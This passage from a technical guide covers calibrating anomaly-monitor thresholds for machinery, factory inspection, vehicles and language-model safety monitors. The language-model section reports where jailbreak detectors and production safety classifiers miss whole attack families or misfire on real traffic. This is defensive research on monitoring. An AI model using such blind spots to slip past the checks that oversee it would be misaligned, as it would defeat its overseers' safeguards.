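The earlier version described both encoders as operating at the same false-alarm rate of 0.1% and compared them by dividing the number of late-life windows above the threshold by the number of healthy windows above it. In the fourth run, the gravitational-wave encoder flagged 3,438 late-life windows and four healthy ones, a ratio of 859.5. The photograph encoder's ratio was 1.97.

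Most of this 436-fold gap came from false alarms. The photograph encoder raised 68 times as many false alarms as the gravitational-wave encoder, while the gravitational-wave encoder flagged only about six times as many late-life windows as the photograph encoder. A ratio with four windows in the denominator is also unstable, since four more false alarms would have halved it.

Although the claim of equal false-alarm rates was wrong, the gravitational-wave encoder still performed better when Sánchez Andreu reset the thresholds so that both encoders flagged about 0.1% of the later healthy windows. In the fourth run, it then detected 49% of late-life windows, compared with 0.5% for the photograph encoder, and it also did better in the other two runs. However, a software error had probably left the gravitational-wave encoder untrained, and Sánchez Andreu withdrew the claim that its training had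 helped.

The audit doesn't show why the false-alarm rates missed their target. The bearings or their operating conditions may have changed between the reference period and the later healthy period, which would make this a case of missing conditions. The method was also weak because it used the same 120 records to define the distance and set the threshold, and because a 0.1% target needs 999 independent examples.

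### Changed lighting in factory inspection

Researchers can study a missing condition more directly by photographing the same objects with and without it. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) does this for factory inspection, with more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of product, including cans, rice and wall plugs. The training images show only products without defects, under regular lighting. One hidden test set uses the same lighting, and another shows the same scenes under a random mixture of regular and changed lighting.

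*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on these images. Entrants had to choose a threshold and mark the defective pixels. The measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of marked pixels that are defective and the share of defective pixels that are marked. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) improved on the 2025 winner.

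| Method | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| SimpleNet | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| RD | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| ISVL (2025 winner) | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4 | 54.4 |

Changed lighting roughly halved the scores of three older methods, but RD and the two newest methods lost little. Heckler-Kram and colleagues credit the competition entrants' robustness partly to augmentation, which alters training images to imitate conditions missing from the photographs. For example, Roming and colleagues randomly scaled pixel values up or down by as much as 20%. They also set the threshold at 1.3 to 1.5 times the 95% quantile of scores on held-out defect-free images, well above most normal scores.

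SuperADD's score fell by three points on average, but the change varied widely between products. The score fell from 11.6 to 0.4 for cans and from 26.4 to 18.4 for wall plugs, but rose slightly for rice.

An F1 score mixes false alarms with misses, so these figures can't show how many sound products a factory would have rejected. Changed lighting can also make defective and sound images harder to tell apart, whatever the threshold. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compared defective and sound images within each lighting condition, without using a threshold. Underexposure reduced the chance that a defective image scores higher than a sound one. The drop was 2.6 percentage points for one version of the detector and 4.0 for another, while overexposure made little difference. Recalibrating the threshold for dim light would therefore not fully restore the detector's performance.

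In *SPARC*, Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that harmless variation caused many of the errors. They took up to eight defect-free images from the new conditions, measured how they differed from one another at each position, and removed that kind of variation before scoring. With this correction, the chance that the PatchCore detector ranked a defective image above a defect-free one rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on the MVTec AD 2 images. On two datasets without deliberate changes in conditions, the effects were small and mixed.

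### Hydraulic cycles and simulated fleets

Engineers sometimes exclude a harmless condition on purpose because it makes the data untidy. In *Blockwise Joint Conformal Prediction for Simultaneous Multi-Component Condition Monitoring of Hydraulic Systems*, Bùi used recordings from a hydraulic test rig that repeats a one-minute cycle. The study excluded 756 of the 2,205 cycles, about a third, from training and calibration because the rig might not have settled into a steady state.

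Classifiers listed the possible states of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. Bùi calibrated the lists so that, in 95% of ten-cycle blocks, they would include the true state of every component in every cycle. With a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, the lists achieved this in 94.6% of stable blocks but only 83.0% of unstable ones. The unstable figure varied widely between random splits of the data.

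A simpler classifier fell only from 97.1% to 94.2%, because its long lists rarely left out the right combination of states. On stable cycles, they allowed an average of 104 of the 144 possible combinations, too many to have been much use to a mechanic.

A missing condition does not always push the error rate over its target. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for tampering with industrial machines' sensors. A program repeatedly predicts how many operating cycles a machine has left, and the monitor calls a human if a prediction conflicts with earlier ones, for instance if the predicted remaining life goes up. The researchers calibrated the monitor on whole machine histories, aiming to flag at most 5% of an untampered machine's readings on average.

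They then simulated fleets of machines. In the smooth fleet, the prediction error drifted slowly. In the switching fleet, operating conditions also shifted the predictions by between −12 and +18 cycles, and the conditions had a 5% chance of switching at each cycle. Each test used 50 machines for calibration and 400 new ones, and the researchers repeated it ten times.

| Calibration fleet | Fleet in service | Average false-alarm rate | Worst of ten repetitions |
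|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Smooth | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Switching | Switching | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Smooth | Switching | 4.0% | 6.1% |

Calibrating on the wrong fleet raised the average from 2.7% to 4.0%. It stayed below the target because the method is conservative and had left some slack. A simpler method, which treated individual readings as exchangeable, averaged 5.9% under the same mismatch and reached 9.7% in its worst repetition. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that calibration machines must come from the operating regimes in which the monitor will be used.

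Even without a mismatch, flagged readings were concentrated in some engines. In a dataset of 100 jet engines, the monitor flagged an average of 2.3% of an engine's readings, but at least 7.6% for each engine in the worst tenth. One false alarm can also lead to more, because the monitor compares each prediction only with earlier ones it accepted, and that history is outdated after a rejection. With the simpler calibration and a short history, the monitor flagged at least a third of the readings from each engine in the worst tenth.

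### Ignored alarms and raised thresholds

In *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, Liu, Chen and Wang calibrated a monitor separately for each case in their data, using records that turbines log every ten minutes. They aimed to flag 0.5% of healthy records, but in later healthy operation the monitor flagged 13.5% on average, ranging from 0.1% at one wind farm to 19.4% at another.

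Each threshold came from at most 6,000 consecutive records, or about six weeks of operation. Six weeks can't cover a year's weather, which may explain part of the gap, although the study doesn't test this.

Liu and colleagues write that analysts have to investigate alarms and that operators often disable unreliable detectors. Arunkumar and colleagues also say that operators switch monitoring off because of nuisance alarms. These are assertions about industrial practice, and neither study measured how operators responded to alarms.

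If a monitor always raises an alarm in fog, crews can reasonably ignore it there, because the alarm doesn't change the chance of a fault. If 1% of foggy runs have a fault, 99 of every 100 investigations find nothing. But crews may start ignoring alarms in clear weather too, where an alarm is still evidence of a fault. Needless stops can also be hazardous, as with emergency braking on a motorway.

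Engineers may instead raise the threshold until the complaints stop. In the earlier fog example, a threshold of 1.64 caught 97% of clear-weather faults but raised an alarm on 91% of harmless foggy inputs. Cutting the false-alarm rate in fog to 5% would require a threshold of 4.64, which catches only 13% of clear-weather faults. If fog makes up 5% of operation, the overall false-alarm rate at this higher threshold would be only 0.25%.

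The wind-turbine study is a real example of the same trade-off. It counted an event when alerts had accumulated to the equivalent of 12 continuous hours. The monitor detected 13 of 18 faults and raised false events in 12 of 19 healthy cases when its threshold was computed from the data used to fit the scoring model. Calibrating on separate data cut the false events to four, but the monitor then detected only five of the 18 faults. At one wind farm, it flagged just 0.1% of healthy records but missed all five faults.

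### Novelty or failure

Some alarms in unfamiliar conditions can be recognized as false only afterward. The taxiing aircraft's position network was trained on data from clear mornings, so when the aircraft first encounters fog, nobody knows whether the network's estimates are still accurate. Until somebody has tested the network in fog, the monitor should arguably raise an alarm, even if the estimates later prove accurate.

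The hydraulic study gives this argument some support. The random forest's lists omitted a component's true state more often during unstable cycles, so a warning that the machine had not settled would have given the operator useful information about the diagnosis. The argument weakens once tests have been done, because if they show that the position network works in fog, the crew learns nothing new from further alarms.

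Whether such an alarm counts as false therefore depends on the monitor's purpose. Suppose an aircraft makes 1,000 taxi runs, ten of them in fog, before anyone has tested its network in fog. The network's position estimate exceeds its error limit in two foggy runs and one clear run. The monitor raises an alarm on all ten foggy runs and no others.

| What the monitor is meant to detect | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses |
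|---|---|---|---|
| Position errors beyond the limit | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Conditions in which nobody has tested the network | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor's purpose also determines what belongs in the calibration set. Engineers should include every harmless condition in which the system works if the monitor detects failures, but only conditions in which they have tested the system if it detects novelty. For example, if they added fog data to a novelty monitor's calibration set before testing the system in fog, they would suppress the alarms meant to alert them to fog.

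The argument for novelty alarms applies less well to factory inspection, where the detector assesses the product itself. A can without defects is still free of defects in dim light, so rejecting it is a false alarm. A separate warning that the picture is too dark to inspect could be justified, since underexposure also makes defects harder to rank, but the right response would be to fix the lamp and retake the picture.

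Manufacturers can also change what counts as a failure. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) simulates this by taking test images labeled "Broken", redefining half of them as normal and adding them to the training data. An alarm that was correct under the old specification is now false for the same image, so engineers also need to revise the labels in the calibration set.

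The aircraft can finish a foggy run safely even though its position estimate was outside the limit for part of the way. Labelling every uneventful run as nominal would therefore put some of the faults the monitor is meant to catch into the calibration set.

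## Language-model monitors calibrated on curated prompts

Developers often set the threshold of a language-model monitor using curated prompts, the tidy questions and instructions that people write to train and test models. Real users' messages can look quite different, so the calibration set may leave out ordinary, harmless conversation.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for jailbreak detectors. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The paper tests four detectors that read a model's internal activity, plus a baseline that scores only the prompt's text, on four open models and twelve families of published attacks.

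### Reference examples and calibration prompts

Each layer of a language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers. An internal detector reduces these numbers to a single score, and three of the four detectors need reference examples to do so. A linear probe, for instance, learns how much weight to give each number by training on prompts labelled harmful or harmless.

A detector called MTK uses 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts them by their distance from the new prompt and computes the average rank of the $k$ nearest harmless ones,

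$$r=\frac{k+1}{2}+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}m_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the number of harmful examples closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless one. If $k$ is 3 and the counts are 0, 2 and 4, the harmless examples hold ranks 1, 4 and 7, and the average is 4. MTK then scores how far the ranks across the layers depart from the usual pattern for harmless prompts.

The calibration prompts are a separate set, all harmless, that turns the score into a decision. If $R$ is the reference set, $C$ the calibration set and $s(x;R)$ the score of prompt $x$, the threshold is

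$$\tau=Q_{1-\alpha}\{s(x;R):x\in C\},$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the usual quantile for a false-alarm target of $\alpha$. Changing $C$ moves the threshold but leaves every score as it was. Changing $R$ alters the scores themselves, including those of the calibration prompts, so engineers must then recompute the threshold.

### Curated instructions and real conversations

Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated each detector to a target of 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of curated instructions. They then measured false alarms on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot.

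| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Text-based baseline | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded the 5% target. Some exceeded it only slightly, and a threshold set from 200 prompts will often miss the target by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore compared the rates with a limit of about 9%, which the rates would rarely exceed by chance alone, and most combinations exceeded that too.

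The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than it did with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference. Thresholds calibrated on one set of real conversations worked better on the other than Dolly thresholds did, though not perfectly.

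This may be partly because Dolly also supplied 300 of the harmless reference examples for MTK and the linear probe. No prompt appeared in both sets, but the calibration prompts still came from a source the detectors already treated as harmless. They scored low and lowered the threshold, much as training pictures would have done for the taxiing aircraft's autoencoder. Familiarity can't fully explain the result, because the text-based baseline has no reference examples and still exceeded its target on all four models.

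### Detection after recalibration

Calibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered MTK's false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average detection rate across the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The linear probe's detection rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The earlier detection rates had depended on thresholds that flagged far too many harmless users, and recalibration didn't make the detectors worse at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

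Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be high for a public chatbot, so Tehabsim and colleagues also tried a 1% target. They compared the results with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual measure of ranking quality. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It doesn't depend on any threshold. The Llama-3 results show that AUROC can reveal very little about detection.

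| Detector on Llama-3 | Average AUROC | Attacks caught, 1% target | Attacks caught, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Text-based baseline | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |

MTK had the highest AUROC but caught less than half as many attacks as the linear probe at the 1% target. The probe caught 41.6% on average, the highest average of any internal detector on any of the four models at that target.

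For example, suppose every attack in a family gets the same score, and 6% of harmless prompts score higher. The AUROC is then 0.94, but a threshold that allows 5% false alarms lies above the attacks' score, so the detector catches none of them. Allowing 7% false alarms would lower the threshold enough to catch them all.

On Llama-2, MTK ranked prompts from one attack family, here called family 1, well, with an AUROC of 0.942, but caught only 11.4% of them at an actual false-alarm rate of 5.4%. At a rate of 7.6%, or 11 more false alarms among 500 harmless prompts, it caught all the family 1 prompts. If the attack and harmless scores had followed normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor with the same AUROC would have caught about 72% of the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

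A slightly different sample of calibration prompts could have greatly changed the Llama-2 result. The failure on Llama-3 was more stable. There, MTK caught one of the 500 prompts in family 1, despite an AUROC of 0.918. The released examples of this family all contain the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a new version with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 0.7% of them on Llama-3.

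Other families had similar gaps. With the 5% target, 11 of the 16 internal detector–model pairs had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. Excluding family 1 reduced the number to nine.

One alternative is to measure ranking only where the false-alarm rate is low enough to be useful. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use the part of the ROC curve with false-alarm rates up to 10% and rescale the area under it so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They built a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and any such help the model gives. On a public test of single requests, the probe had a higher ordinary AUROC (0.962) than three language models used as classifiers, but all three scored higher than the probe on the partial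 measure.

With its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests in this test, more than any of the three classifiers. But it also flagged 2% of the harmless requests, while the classifiers each flagged less than 0.3%. Detection rates at the same target false-alarm rate aren't comparable when the actual rates differ this much.

### Changing the reference examples

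Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether a detector that misses a family of attacks improves when its harmful reference examples include similar prompts. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful examples with prompts that resembled family 1 but did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They recalibrated the threshold for 5% false alarms each time and averaged the results over three versions of the reference set.

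| Model | Family 1: original | Family 1: control | Family 1: targeted | Other 11: original | Other 11: control | Other 11: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the targeted examples raised detection of family 1 to 100% and lowered detection of the other families by six or seven percentage points. The control changed almost nothing on these models, so both effects come from the content of the new examples. On Llama-2, the control lowered detection of the other families by at least as much as the targeted examples did, which suggests that the loss came from removing the old examples. On Mistral, the targeted examples reduced detection of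 family 1 and left the detector nearly useless against the other families.

The way MTK scores prompts may partly explain this. On the three models where the change helped, fewer harmful examples ranked ahead of the nearest harmless ones for family 1 prompts than for ordinary harmless prompts. Reference examples resembling the family presumably raised that number and made the ranks look unusual. On Mistral, family 1 prompts started with more harmful examples ahead than ordinary harmless prompts did.

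Chance differences in the reference set can also matter. When the researchers redrew it at random on Mistral and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of family 1 ranged from 0% to 100%. The choice of test prompts often mattered about as much, so they don't conclude that the reference set is always the main source of variation. Out of about 50 runs per model, the configurations released with MTK had the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on Llama-2. Results from a single released configuration may therefore overstate typical performance.

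These experiments used fairly small open models first released in 2023 and 2024, and the attackers did not try to adapt to the detectors. Some of the detectors were adaptations of the originals, so the figures are not a ranking of the methods. WildChat's harmless labels came from an automatic system, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct. Catching an attack prompt also doesn't necessarily prevent harm. When the researchers checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of being usable. These problems with attacks affect the calibration result least, because it depends only on harmless prompts.

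### Thresholds from production traffic

AI companies can calibrate on production traffic, the messages that users send to a working service. This traffic contains the right kinds of prompt, and there is enough of it to calibrate for the very low false-alarm rates that public services need. A false-alarm limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples, so 200 curated prompts would be too few even if they resembled real use.

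*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For three successive systems, Anthropic used WildChat, a public set of conversations, to set thresholds for a flag rate of 0.1%. The systems then refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries in Anthropic's production traffic.

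Here a public set of real conversations gave thresholds that were stricter than the target required, the opposite of what happened with Dolly. Part of the third system's shortfall arose because it refuses a query only if both of its stages flag it, but Cunningham and colleagues had calibrated the second stage as if it worked alone.

The newest system ran in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without affecting the answers. Over December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 2025 version of the classifiers had refused 0.38%.

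In this system, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, a design that Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also describes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Refusing that much traffic would be unacceptable, but a false alarm at this stage requires only some extra computation, so the probe's threshold can be much lower. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also describes using probes before a model-based reviewer in the system that monitors the company's own use of its models.

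A flag rate on production traffic isn't quite a false-alarm rate, because some of the traffic is harmful and nobody has labelled all of it. The difference matters at very low targets. Suppose two in every 1,000 conversations are attacks, and engineers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of all traffic, or one conversation in 1,000. Even a monitor that perfectly separated attacks from harmless conversations would miss half the attacks. At a 5% target, the same attacks would barely affect the threshold.

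Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind choose the threshold that minimises a weighted error, instead of using a fixed target. They measure this error on short prompts, some harmless (including user traffic with personal details removed) and others requesting help with cyberattacks. They give false alarms a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5, so they accept up to ten more percentage points of misses to avoid one point of false alarms.

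Their tests show that real traffic can still lack an important condition. The validation set contained no long prompts, so the researchers combined harmless coding requests with whole software projects to make prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). Each probe flagged less than 2% of short harmless prompts, but between 0% and 82% of the long ones, depending on the probe's design.

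The probe that flagged 82% combines the highest values from anywhere in the prompt, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain a high one. A probe that averages over the whole prompt flagged none of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 88% of the attacks placed inside long prompts. The design the researchers selected for further tests flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts and missed 3% of the attacks.

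The validation set also lacked harmless questions about security. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on such questions acceptable, and their weighted test error gives them one twenty-fifth the weight of false alarms on ordinary prompts.

Alfano and colleagues found similar differences when they set one threshold for a mixture of sources. They aimed to flag 5% of harmless sessions, and counted whole sessions because one false alarm can interrupt legitimate work. On new sessions from the same sources, the false-alarm rate was 5.4% overall. By source, the rate was 2.5% for artificial sessions generated by an automated attacker, 6.9% for sessions from real deployment, and 9.6% and 19.3% for sessions from two outside suppliers. The highest rate is very uncertain because it is based on only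 57 sessions, 11 of which were flagged. Calibrating on the artificial sessions alone would have lowered the threshold and caused even more false alarms in real use.

The same threshold flagged only 18 of 3,217 harmless sessions, or 0.56%, in a separate collection of real programming work. Such a monitor would rarely interrupt most programmers, but it could interrupt people doing legitimate security work many times as often. Gao warns that an invalid threshold can concentrate false alarms in this way, and recommends reporting results separately for different groups.

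## Choosing, collecting and cleaning the data

Engineers can avoid many of these problems by planning a calibration set before they record it. They should settle definitions and exclusions before looking at any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the ones that make the monitor look good. A workable order is:

1. Define the failure in measurable terms, such as a heading error above 7 degrees, and choose a way to measure it that doesn't depend on the monitor.
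2. List the operating conditions and faults the system could meet.
3. Choose the independent unit, such as a run, a vehicle, a machine or a user.
4. Set the number of units to record in each condition.
5. Collect the examples.
6. Label them all by the same method, whatever their scores.
7. Remove duplicates.
8. Freeze the set, with a record of where each example came from.

The independent unit is the largest group of examples that share the same circumstances. If a monitor will run on new motors, the unit is the motor, and 100 hours of recordings from four motors count as four examples. For a language-model monitor, the unit is often the user, because one person's messages tend to resemble each other. The minimums given earlier apply to units, so a 5% false-alarm limit set for fog alone needs at least 19 foggy runs, however many pictures each run contains.

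### A list of sensor faults

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, laser scanners and radars into five categories by root cause. They also released a toolkit of 94 routines that imitate these faults in recorded data.

| Root cause | Camera | Laser scanner | Radar | Routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens | Ageing laser | Amplifier losing gain | 26 |
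| Environment | Mud on the window | Fog | Ghost echoes from nearby structures | 34 |
| Alignment or settings | Uncorrected lens distortion | Shifted mounting | Antenna pointing off-axis | 9 |
| Software | Half of the picture lost | Valid returns filtered out | Outdated list of objects | 16 |
| Several causes together | Cracked lens with condensation | Faulty scanner in fog | Heat-warped casing with ghost echoes | 9 |

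Public datasets of difficult driving mostly contain bad weather, as Possenti and colleagues point out, so a calibration set assembled from them would lack most of the other rows. The list also includes faults that a score for how unusual a picture is can't detect. A camera whose software driver has frozen may keep sending its last good picture, which looks ordinary. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking timestamps to catch software faults and comparing sensors with one another to catch misalignment.

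Not every fault on such a list causes a failure. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected 24 kinds of camera and laser-scanner fault into simulated drives by Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, which combines data from both sensors. They ran each scenario with and without the fault and counted only the safety violations, such as collisions, that the fault had caused. Across 100 scenarios, a tilted laser scanner caused 95 violations on average and a tilted camera fewer than one. A cracked camera lens caused 34, but a misted one caused almost none. If a monitor is meant to detect failures, runs in which the car drives safely despite a misted lens belong among the nominal examples.

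The colour shift hardly changed the unreliability score in Tao and colleagues' simulated car, but in these tests a similar white-balance fault caused about nine violations per 100 scenarios in Apollo. The software classified green traffic lights as red under a reddish tint, and yellow lights as green under a yellowish tint. Tao and colleagues tested a different system, but a fault that barely affects a score can still affect the driving.

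### Covering every pair of conditions

Suppose engineers list three kinds of weather, three times of day and three states of the camera. These make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, but the nine runs below include every pair of values. Each cell gives the state of the camera.

| Weather | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Healthy | Dirty lens | Misaligned |
| Rain | Dirty lens | Misaligned | Healthy |
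| Fog | Misaligned | Healthy | Dirty lens |

Nine runs are enough because each covers three pairs. The rainy run at dusk, for example, covers rain with dusk, rain with misalignment, and dusk with misalignment. Fewer than nine runs could not cover all 27 pairs.

The saving grows with the number of conditions. A fourth condition with three values, such as the type of road, triples the number of combinations to 81, but nine well-chosen runs still cover every pair. Thirteen such conditions have about 1.6 million combinations, but 15 runs can cover every pair.

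Covering every pair of conditions can still miss problems that need three at once. Oncoming headlights may flare across a dirty, wet lens at night, but the only rainy night run in the table has a healthy camera. Engineers should add such combinations when they see a physical reason for them. Tian and colleagues inject two faults together if one event could cause both. For instance, strong light can overexpose the camera and also interfere with the laser scanner, so neither sensor can make up for the other.

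Nine runs are far too few to set a threshold, but engineers can use them to find which conditions raise the score and where they need more recordings. A third of the runs are foggy, so engineers should correct for the oversampling of fog before pooling the runs with ordinary recordings.

### Field trials

In a targeted field trial, engineers look for a rare condition, for instance by driving on foggy mornings or fitting a worn bearing to a test bench. The scores are realistic because the sensors, software and surroundings are real. However, 40 foggy runs may come from only three mornings in one town, and a deliberately damaged bearing may not vibrate like one that has worn out.

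Test teams also avoid conditions that could hurt people or destroy equipment. When Tian and colleagues repeated some of their simulated faults on a real vehicle, they left out those that would have damaged the sensors and used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. Such trials can therefore lack the most severe failures.

### Fault injection

Fault injection adds an artificial fault to a real recording, so engineers know exactly when the fault starts and how severe it is. They can also compare scores for the same scene with and without it. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit offers four severity levels for most faults and can make a gradual fault, such as an ageing laser, worsen over a series of frames.

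For some faults, the severity levels follow a physical formula. The fog routine for laser scanners multiplies the strength of a return from distance $r$ by

$$e^{-2\sigma r},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the density of the fog and the 2 accounts for the light's journey out and back. It also discards returns from beyond the visibility limit, $V=3.912/\sigma$. With a visibility of 100 metres, a return from 25 metres away keeps about 14% of its strength.

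Most of the other levels are educated guesses. Possenti and colleagues have not compared them with measurements from damaged sensors, and they advise users to treat results as "sensitivity evidence" rather than safety figures. The routines also alter finished images and point clouds instead of simulating the physics inside the sensor.

An injected fault can score differently from the real one. Suppose engineers paint digital mud onto pictures, and its hard edges raise the anomaly score more than the softer edges of real mud would. A threshold set from these pictures would be too high and miss many real cases. If real mud scored higher than digital mud, the threshold would be lower than necessary and cause extra false alarms.

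The choice of examples can add to the error. For a few of their illustrations, Possenti and colleagues tried 100 random fault patterns and showed the one with the most visible effect. This makes the illustrations clear, but a calibration set built the same way would contain only conspicuous faults.

### Simulation and generated data

A full simulation also shows what happens after the fault, because the simulated car reacts to its sensor readings. Engineers can record crashes without hurting anyone and repeat a rare event as often as they like.

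Tian and colleagues tested how well their simulated failures carried over to a real vehicle running Apollo. They chose five groups of faults, picked ten simulated violations from each, tried to reproduce them, and repeated the selection five times. To recreate the faults, they covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the laser scanner, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors.

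| Fault | Simulated violations that recurred, on average |
|---|---|
| Covered camera lens | 60% |
| Specks on the camera lens | 62% |
| Moved laser scanner | 80% |
| Tilted laser scanner | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

Between 8% and 40% of the simulated failures did not recur, depending on the fault. The real-world versions were also imitations, with confetti used in place of mud. The test can't show how many real failures the simulator would never produce, and it didn't measure anomaly scores.

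Another problem is that Tian and colleagues found the failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered each fault to make the drive more dangerous and kept the worst versions. This method found more violations than random sampling did, but the resulting failures are more extreme than those that occur in service. If extreme faults also have higher scores, a threshold set from them will be too high to catch ordinary ones.

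Engineers can also use an image generator to turn a clear scene into a foggy one, or a language model to write thousands of unusual but harmless prompts. Generated data are varied and easy to produce, and the original labels often still apply, since fog doesn't change the true position of an aircraft. But the generator may leave traces that raise the anomaly score for reasons unrelated to fog. It may also produce mostly typical fog and miss the unusual cases that would have set the threshold.

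Engineers can check any kind of artificial data by imitating a condition for which they already have real recordings, then comparing the scores of the artificial and real data. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) describes a formal test of whether a new batch of data contains examples from a different distribution than a trusted set. In simulations, the best versions of the test almost always detected such a batch with as few as 20 trusted calibration examples. Even if the scores match for one condition, the artificial versions of other conditions may be unrealistic.

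### Recordings triggered by the monitor

A monitor can also collect examples while the system is in service by saving the sensor data whenever it raises an alarm. Engineers then get real recordings without having to store all the data. The sensors in Aslam and colleagues' project produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, so a car that drove 200 kilometres a day would generate more than six terabytes.

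Aslam and colleagues tested this in a car park with an actor lying in the path of their Volkswagen. The perception software's training data had no pictures of people lying down. The anomaly monitor flagged the scene, the car stopped, and the system saved the recording. After the researchers retrained the perception software on this recording, the monitor no longer flagged the same situation. The demonstration covered only one scene and did not measure error rates.

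When an alarm disappears after retraining, engineers need to confirm that the system now handles the scene. The alarm could also have disappeared because the recording was added only to the monitor's nominal data, which would not have made the car any better at recognising the person.

The main weakness, which affects any set built from past alarms, is that the monitor never records the failures it doesn't detect. Saving a random 2% of the runs without an alarm would help show what normal operation looks like, but if five of all the runs without an alarm contained a missed failure, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

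Engineers therefore also need triggers that don't depend on the anomaly score, such as a driver taking over, sudden braking or a complaint. Aslam and colleagues' car, for example, also saves data when its camera software and laser-scanner software disagree.

### Unnoticed faults in the nominal set

Suppose engineers want a 1% false-alarm rate and have 10,000 runs that they believe are nominal, but 200 of the runs (2%) contain unnoticed faults and have the highest scores. The rank rule sets the threshold at the 9,901st lowest score. The faulty runs occupy ranks 9,801 to 10,000, so the threshold falls in the middle of them, and the monitor misses about half of all future faults of this kind. It also raises almost no false alarms, which engineers could easily mistake for good performance.

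In a large set where a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples are top-scoring faults, the outcome depends on whether $\varepsilon$ exceeds the target $\alpha$:

$$\text{miss rate}=1-\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ if } \varepsilon>\alpha,\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{\alpha-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\ \text{ if } \varepsilon\le\alpha.$$

With a 1% false-alarm target, the monitor misses 80% of these faults if contamination is 5%. If contamination is 0.5%, it catches them all, and the only effect is that the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.5%. Strict targets are therefore the most vulnerable to contamination.

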